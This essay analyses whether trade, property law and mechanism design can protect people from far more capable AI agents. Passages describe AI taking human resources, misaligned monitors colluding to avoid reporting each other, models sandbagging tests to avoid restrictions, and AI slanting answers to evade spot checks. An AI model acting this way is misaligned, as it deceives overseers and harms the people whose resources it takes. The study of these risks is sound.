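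There is evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side still had something to offer the other.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the protection ends if people have nothing left to offer. The AI's best strategy would then be to seize people's resources. Owning things the AI wants would protect them only until it had bought those things. The peace might fail earlier, because cooperation in their model requires that the game have no known end. If an AI could predict its last useful trade with people, it would have no future trades to protect at that point, and both sides would have less reason to cooperate in earlier rounds. Salib and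 Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful systems and set aside any that could reliably overpower humanity.

### Can people stay useful?

Comparative advantage is one reason to expect trade to last. The economics writer Noah Smith applies the idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He thinks most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at every task, depending on what else the AI could be doing.

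Smith gives the example of a doctor's appointment. In an hour, a certain amount of computing power can provide $1,000 worth of medical care, while a human doctor can provide $200 worth. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. The AI is five times as productive as the doctor at medicine, but using it there would take it away from more valuable work. Smith argues that more computing power wouldn't change this, as long as the total is limited and there are more valuable uses for it.

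The argument depends on people not using up the resources that limit the AI. People don't need computer chips to live, but they do need energy and land. Suppose the energy and land that support the doctor for an hour could instead run AI worth $300. Whoever controls those resources would gain $100 by taking them from her, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine. Smith compares this to horses, which were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but people had better uses for the land and labour that horses required. Salib and Goldstein draw the same distinction, and write that an AI short of energy would have reason to take over power production and let people starve.

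Smith considers this outcome unlikely, because making chips requires much more than energy and because governments would probably intervene. Two years later, in a preface to a repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he emphasised intervention more and called for laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. Such laws could protect people from the owners of AI as long as governments remained stronger than those owners, but they would do little against a party that governments couldn't control.

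Remaining useful may not be enough either. Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people could produce 97 units of output by itself and 100 with their help, before counting what it gives them in return. It would leave them at most 3% of the resources, so it wouldn't support them if they needed 10%. Comparative advantage shows that people's work is worth something, but Mohseni's condition requires it to be worth more than the resources they need.

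### Law among AI systems

The economist Robin Hanson has a solution that doesn't require people to be useful. As Mohseni recounts, he argued in 2009 that the most important thing is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. Hanson compares the situation to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need low prices and protection from theft, but they don't need their neighbours to share their values or want their labour. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stay secure. At 3% a year above inflation, for example, €10,000 grows to about €192,000 in a century.

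AI systems might enforce a neutral law out of self-interest. If many of them own property and trade with each other, they need a way to settle disputes. If the same law protects people and some systems take people's land, the others might doubt that their own property is safe, trade less and spend more on defence.

In Mohseni's model, this would be a loss from conflict that people didn't have to inflict themselves. It would also grow with the AI economy, so it needn't become negligible, whereas the damage from human sabotage might. If an AI that no longer needed people expected to lose more than a tenth of its output this way, the condition could hold even if people were powerless.

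For this to work, however, AI systems would have to see the theft of human property as a threat to their own. The colonists Hume described kept detailed property laws among themselves while they took Indian land. AI systems could likewise protect each other's property but not people's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection in a debate below *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024). He argues that if no AI system cares about people, all of them could gain by agreeing to take what people own, and that very capable systems should be able to reach such an agreement.

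Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay, thinks AI systems may have reason to protect weaker parties. Today's most capable system may eventually be much weaker than its successors, so it could benefit from a norm against harming the less capable. People likewise protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. But a rule that protected older AI systems would give such a system what it wanted, and wouldn't have to cover people.

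The law also needs enforcers. In Mohseni's model of competing AI variants, those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose an aligned variant leaves people 10% of its resources, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch the misaligned variant half the time and take 15% of its resources when they do, it loses only 7.5% on average, so it spreads. If they take 40%, it loses 20% on average and dies out.

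But if the monitors come from the same population, and the misaligned ones don't report each other, detection becomes less likely as misaligned variants spread. In this example, once more than half the population is misaligned, the expected penalty is below 10% and the misaligned variants take over. Byrnes worries about something similar with police, judges and soldiers. He thinks human institutions work because nearly everyone in them cares about following norms, and he doesn't expect the same of AI systems by default.

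Even if the law holds, savings may not buy enough. AI systems could legally outbid people for energy and farmland, just as the company in Maria's valley might buy up the water. People who already owned energy and land would become richer, while those who had relied on wages might not be able to afford food. Hanson's law would protect what people owned when their labour lost its value, but many people own very little.

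### Would it bother to harm people?

Barnett also argues that a far stronger AI may have no reason to attack. He agrees that people's ability to retaliate will decline as their work becomes less important, but says they will also become less of an obstacle, so harming them will be easier but less useful. He points out that hunter-gatherers today rarely interfere with anyone else's plans. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have more reason to oppose them.

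This removes the motive to harm people to stop them from interfering, but not the motive to take their resources. If people hold a tenth of all resources, taking them would raise the AI's share from 90% to 100%, a gain of 11%. If they hold a thousandth, the gain is only 0.1%, and a small disadvantage to taking them or a little concern for people could be enough to prevent it. People would then be safest if they could live well on a tiny share. Mohseni accepts that growth makes people easier to support, but thinks technology can reduce their need for land, food and energy only so far.

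An AI could also harm people without meaning to, as people harm wild animals when they clear a forest. Barnett considers this unlikely because people, unlike animals, can negotiate, trade and organize. But Byrnes argues that the terms people can negotiate will get worse as they have less to offer and as a war against them would do the AI less damage. Eventually, an AI might offer them only a painless death in return for not resisting, which they could still prefer to a painful one.

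Barnett replies that even if AI systems extorted concessions, people wouldn't end up worse off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would create more value overall. That doesn't follow. In Maria's case, the canal raised the two farms' total income from €60,000 to €100,000, but hers fell from €30,000 to €7,000. Barnett would be right only if people kept what they already had whenever bargaining failed. Mohseni agrees that they would then be no worse off than before AI, but an AI that wanted their land and energy could leave them with less without starting a war.

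Finally, Barnett suggests that people could enhance their own abilities, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. This would reduce the inequality behind the problem that Hobbes and Hume described. But it would protect only people who could get the technology and were willing to use it, and they would have to keep up with AI systems that were still improving.

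## Can rules correct for unequal ability and stay neutral?

As long as somebody can enforce the rules, designers can try to write ones that make up for differences in ability. Golf does this with handicaps, which give weaker players extra strokes so they can compete with much better ones. But a handicap depends on a player's past scores, so a good golfer can get extra strokes by playing badly on purpose. Golfers call this sandbagging, and AI researchers use the same word for models that deliberately do badly on tests.

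### Names and abilities

A rule that passes the name-swapping test is neutral between names. It would also be neutral between abilities if participants with the same tastes and money gained nothing from being better at planning or prediction. A second-price auction for one painting nearly meets both standards, provided the bidders know what the painting is worth to them, because a rival gains nothing by predicting Maria's bid. A first-price auction is neutral only between names, because there the same prediction halved Maria's expected gain.

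Golf handicaps are also neutral between players, whoever they are, since any two players with the same scores get the same stroke allowance. They correct for ability using scores that players submit, so players can manipulate their handicaps. The organiser could instead watch everyone play and judge who is good, but outsiders couldn't easily check that judgement, so the rule would no longer be credibly neutral.

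Either way, the organiser must be able to observe ability. Strategy-proof rules and batch auctions don't require this, because they make a particular ability less useful to everyone. But how well they work can depend on who takes part. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a prediction market that included slow traders. When the other traders followed simple programmed strategies, clearing trades in batches turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 per run into a gain of 9.2. When Claude models read the news and made the forecasts, batching no longer protected the slow traders.

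A rule can narrow the gap between stronger and weaker agents while causing the market to settle more contracts wrongly. In the simulation, the market also paid an automated monitor to look for news. When it paid only for new evidence, users whose agents ran on Claude Sonnet earned about 12.5 more per run, in the simulation's own units, than users of the weaker Claude Haiku. When it paid for every report, the gap was about 2.9, which six runs were too few to distinguish from zero. But in the runs with programmed traders, paying for every report encouraged the monitor to repeat old news, and the market settled 2.22 contracts wrongly per run instead of 0.80.

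### Equal budgets

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The result is fair by his "envy test" if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover clamshells to their own.

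Equal budgets remove the advantage of being rich, but a cleverer bidder may still win more. Suppose Maria and a rival each have 100 tokens and submit sealed bids for ten identical hours of computing time, with each hour going to the higher bidder. Maria bids 10 tokens on every hour. Her rival predicts this, bids 11 on nine of the hours, and wins those nine.

The organiser can prevent this by charging a single price and adjusting it until demand matches supply. At 20 tokens an hour, each of them can afford five hours, and predicting Maria's plans doesn't get the rival any more. Maria may still benefit less from her hours, though. Suppose she can produce €10 worth of work in an hour of computing time, while her rival's better agent can produce €40 worth:

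| Division of the ten hours | Maria's output | Rival's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten to the rival | €0 | €400 | €400 |
| Five each | €50 | €200 | €250 |
| Eight to Maria, two to the rival | €80 | €80 | €160 |

The even split passes the envy test because both agents get the same hours. Only the last division equalises their results, but it produces €240 less than the first, a loss economists call the price of fairness. The organiser would also have to know how productive each agent is. If the rival claimed to produce only €10 an hour, it would get five hours instead of two.

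Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better and get more out of what they win. Dworkin saw a similar problem with human talents in 1981. He imagined people who didn't know their own earning power, asked how much insurance they would buy against its being low, and proposed collecting the premiums through an income tax. A government can collect this tax without measuring talent, but it takes money from hard-working people as well as talented ones.

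An agent must also know what its user wants to be able to spend the budget well. Chen and colleagues cite Project Swap, an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. The outcome scored 0.55 by people's own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. The agents' imprecise picture of what people wanted accounted for 85% of the shortfall.

Special currencies already work in some places. The charity Feeding America gives food banks an internal currency to bid for donated food, with more going to those in greater need. It holds daily rounds of sealed bids, so food banks without staff to watch auctions can compete. A similar system for AI agents would have to limit each person to one budget, perhaps with personhood credentials. It would also have to restrict people from selling their tokens for ordinary money, or rich users could buy everyone else's. People without agents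 would need some other way to take part.

### Better agents and closer matches

A government could also give everyone a reasonably good agent, as some countries provide lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. This would help people whose own agents might exceed their budgets or fall for simple tricks.

But those who could afford a better agent would still have an advantage in negotiations. Their agents could also practise privately against the public one until they found terms it accepted too readily. The public agent could vary its behaviour at random, like Maria with her die, but its designers would first have to work out which variations were safe. Paying for millions of public agents might be worthwhile for disputes over rent or wages, but less so for small sales such as used bicycles.

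Another option is to match agents of similar ability, as chess tournaments and online games often do. This protects weaker agents from the strongest ones, but it also prevents useful trades. If the only person selling the bike Maria wants has a much stronger agent than hers, the two can't make a deal. Matching therefore works better when participants can easily find someone else to trade with.

Strong agents can also get around the matching. In online games, experts sometimes open new accounts to play against beginners. An agent could do the same, or lose a few small deals on purpose before a large one.

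### Separate markets for people and machines

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, recommends separating fast AI trading from simpler human trading. He wrote the paper for the annual central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole. His main concern is asymmetric understanding, in which one party can predict the other's responses while the other systematically misreads the first.

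Under asymmetric understanding, one side could see all the data and still misread the other's strategy. This differs from asymmetric information, in which one party knows more facts. For example, two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise because one has better data, but they both know how a rise affects bonds, so they can understand each other's reasons.

Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 match between the computer program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Both sides could see the whole board, but professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and people later worked out why it was good, which ended the asymmetry for that move.

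If people can't work out AI traders' strategies, audits and disclosure will protect them less. People may also be unable to tell what information lies behind a price change, which could make them reluctant to buy when prices suddenly fall. Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario worth preparing for. He thinks the benefits of AI will probably outweigh its risks.

His proposed remedy is one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue malfunctioned, people could still trade in the slow one, which would also preserve human trading skills. Regulators could shut down AI trading more safely if essential business could move to the slow venue.

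The main drawback of separate fast and slow venues is lower liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. Buyers and sellers have a harder time finding a good match when they are split between two venues. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that speed races in London cost other traders about 50 cents per €10,000 traded. If prices in a slow venue were worse by €1 per €10,000, those traders would do better in the fast market, at least on ordinary days. The stronger argument for separation is therefore protection in a crisis.

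Some investors are already moving away from continuous trading. Chen and colleagues cite figures for large companies' stocks on Euronext Amsterdam, where continuous trading fell from 65% of volume in 2020 to less than 45% in 2025 as investors moved to the end-of-day auction. These figures exclude firms trading for themselves. The shift suggests that a slower venue can attract enough traders to be useful, although it may reduce liquidity in the markets they leave.

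A ban on AI agents in the slow venue would be hard to enforce. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* notes that agents can imitate human mouse movements and scrolling, and that developers soon get around new barriers. Someone could also ask an AI system what to buy and enter the order by hand. The paper argues more generally that blocking agents harms the people they work for, including those who can't afford a lawyer or broker. A venue that accepts only simple orders and processes them slowly avoids these problems because it can work without identifying who or what sent them.

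### Why handicaps invite concealment

A designer might want to place tighter limits on strong agents when they trade in the same market as weak ones. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, explain that this is difficult because an agent can understate its abilities, though it can't overstate them. For example, a program that can break into a server can fail a hacking test on purpose, but a program without that ability can't pass.

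In their model, a person sets a limit on what an agent may do, such as how much it may spend. Suppose the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1,000. The agent knows the right amount for each job and the person doesn't, but the agent wants to spend *b* euros more than that. The person's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and what the agent spends.

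Raising the limit helps on jobs that need more than the limit allows. But it also lets the agent overspend on some jobs that need less. For a limit of *a* euros that is at least as large as *b*, these effects balance when

(1,000 − *a*)² = *b*².

The best limit is therefore 1,000 − *b*. Now suppose a weak agent can spend at most €700 on a job, because it can't handle larger ones, while a strong agent can spend up to €1,000. If the person knew which was which, these would be the best limits:

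| How much the agents overspend | Weak agent's limit | Strong agent's limit | Does the strong agent gain by feigning weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak by €100, strong by €400 | €700 | €600 | Yes |
| Weak by €400, strong by €100 | €600 | €900 | No |

In the first row, the strong agent can raise its limit to €700 by failing the test. In the second row, failing would lower the strong agent's limit to €600, and the weak agent can't get the higher limit because it can't pass the test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that such limits work only if they never get tighter as tested ability rises. If more capable agents are also more biased, the person can do just as well by setting one limit for everyone without testing.

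A handicap based on a test of ability gives agents worse terms for doing better. If strong agents can get the weak agents' terms by failing, they all have reason to fail, and everyone ends up with the same terms. The organiser could pay strong agents to reveal their ability, but the payment would have to make up for everything they lost through the handicap, leaving them no worse off than if they had hidden it.

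Some models already hide their abilities in controlled tests. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which models performed worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions, and evidence that models can do badly on tests of dangerous abilities without lowering their general scores. Researchers have tried to expose hidden abilities by adding a little random noise to models. Better tests would make handicaps more practical, but strong agents have reason to underperform on purpose as long as they can do it undetected.

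An organiser could instead handicap agents according to their results, for example by taking a share of their winnings. An agent could then avoid the handicap only by winning less. But agents that were merely lucky would also pay, and the charge would reduce the reward for bringing good information to a market. If the rate rose with an agent's winnings, its owner could avoid the higher rates by splitting the winnings among several accounts, unless each person was limited to one.

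### Let AI systems compete and people judge

In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025), Buterin proposes that people make a small number of careful judgements, which AI systems use as a guide when making many more decisions. No single AI system would be in charge. Anyone could enter one in a competition, and the mechanism would reward those that best matched the human judgements.

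One use is dividing money among thousands of open-source software projects. Competing AI systems estimate how much each project has contributed, while a human jury answers a small sample of questions, such as which of two projects mattered more. The systems whose estimates best fit the jury's answers have the most influence over the final division and earn rewards.

This tries to make the most capable AI systems useful to everyone by rewarding them for serving goals that people have chosen, but it doesn't make the systems equally capable. It also saves people a great deal of work, because the jury checks only some of the answers, and an AI system that doesn't know which ones has to take care with all of them.

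Spot checks are better at catching widespread manipulation than rare manipulation. Suppose an AI system gives 10,000 answers and the jury checks 200 at random. If the system has slanted 500 answers to favour its owner, the chance that the jury checks none of them is less than 1 in 20,000. If it has slanted only ten, that chance is about 82%. The jury can reduce the risk by checking the most valuable decisions more often, but it still has to be able to recognise a slanted answer.

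The AI systems must also be independent. If they all come from the same underlying model, they may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They might also learn to favour one another. Bergemann and colleagues show that linking two agents' rewards can make both act almost exactly as the designer wants, but the designer has to know something about how the agents' biases are related. The result shows only that good behaviour is one possible equilibrium, so it doesn't rule out collusion.

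People may be able to judge an AI system without being able to do its work. Bergemann and colleagues also model a weak monitor that can't tell which action is right but can see how biased a stronger agent is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor chooses from a set of reward schemes, each of which corrects a particular bias. If it chooses the wrong one, the strong agent will sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. Even a moderately biased monitor therefore has reason to choose correctly, and the strong agent then does what the designer wants.

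That protection disappears if the monitor misreads the agent's bias, as it might under asymmetric understanding. Brunnermeier warns that people who have to approve AI decisions they don't understand will approve them blindly. They may also stop checking if there are too many decisions to approve. Buterin's jury might avoid this overload by answering only a few questions, but it would still need time, relevant knowledge and protection from influence by AI systems.

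### Officials or fixed rules?

Officials can consider things that a fixed rule leaves out. A judge, for example, might refuse to enforce a contract that one side couldn't reasonably have understood. But the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) how courts can favour stronger parties even when judges are impartial.

Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies. Repeat players can write the standard contracts, build expertise and get to know court officials. They can also accept a loss in one case if their approach works over many. When a judge treats both sides as equally able to present their cases, the repeat player benefits from being better prepared.

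Repeat players can also influence the rules. Suppose an insurer faces 100 similar claims for €10,000 each, and one customer has a case strong enough to set a precedent for all of them. Losing that case would cost the insurer €1 million, so it offers her €30,000 to settle. She gets three times what she claimed, but the other 99 customers get no precedent to rely on. By settling the cases it expects to lose and fighting those it expects to win, the insurer can gradually move the law in its favour.

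A company whose AI agent handles a million disputes a year would have the same advantages on a larger scale. Galanter thought one-shotters could improve their position by organising, as workers do in unions, because an organisation can act as a repeat player. Agents could make organising easier. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that people's agents could identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints.

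Brunnermeier worries that AI systems will learn to predict officials, who leave a long record of speeches and decisions. Central banks, for example, sometimes keep it unclear whether they would rescue a failing bank, so that banks don't take risks expecting help. An AI system might work out what the central bank would do. It could even help create a crisis so dangerous that the central bank had to step in.

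Detailed rules have a similar weakness. A regulator might sort loans into 100 types and require banks to hold more of their own money against the riskier types. An AI system could then search for loans that were riskier than their type suggested. A single requirement for all loans would leave less to exploit, but it would discourage safe lending. Brunnermeier recommends strict, blunt rules like this where regulators understand less than the firms they regulate, but admits that they are a retreat.

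He also thinks that genuine randomness, within limits announced in advance, is the only kind of unpredictability that would survive. Suppose a firm could gain €100,000 by breaking a rule, and inspectors check 5% of firms at random. If they catch the firm, they take back the gain and impose a fine. If the fine is more than €1.9 million, the firm should expect to lose money by cheating, however well it understands the inspectors. But this works only if the inspectors can recognise the violation and the firm can pay the fine.

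An AI system can practise against a fixed rule in private and keep using an exploit until somebody changes the rule. It can't make an exact copy of an official to practise on, and an official who discovers the trick may be able to reverse the decision. Officials therefore deal with new exploits better than fixed rules do. But firms that deal with the same officials regularly can learn their habits, lobby them and offer them jobs, which doesn't work on a fixed rule. Blunt rules seem safer where the same firms return often and violations are easy to measure. Discretion is more useful for rare cases that the people writing the rule couldn't foresee.

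Even a fixed rule needs someone who can change it. The economist Lynne Kiesling points out on her blog, Knowledge Problem, that mechanism design doesn't settle who should have this power. Her example is a local electricity market in which household devices bid for power every few minutes. Prices rise automatically when demand is too high, but an operator can also revise the market's rules when conditions change. If only large firms have the time and expertise to comment on those revisions, they can shape the rules for everyone, even though each rule treats all participants alike.
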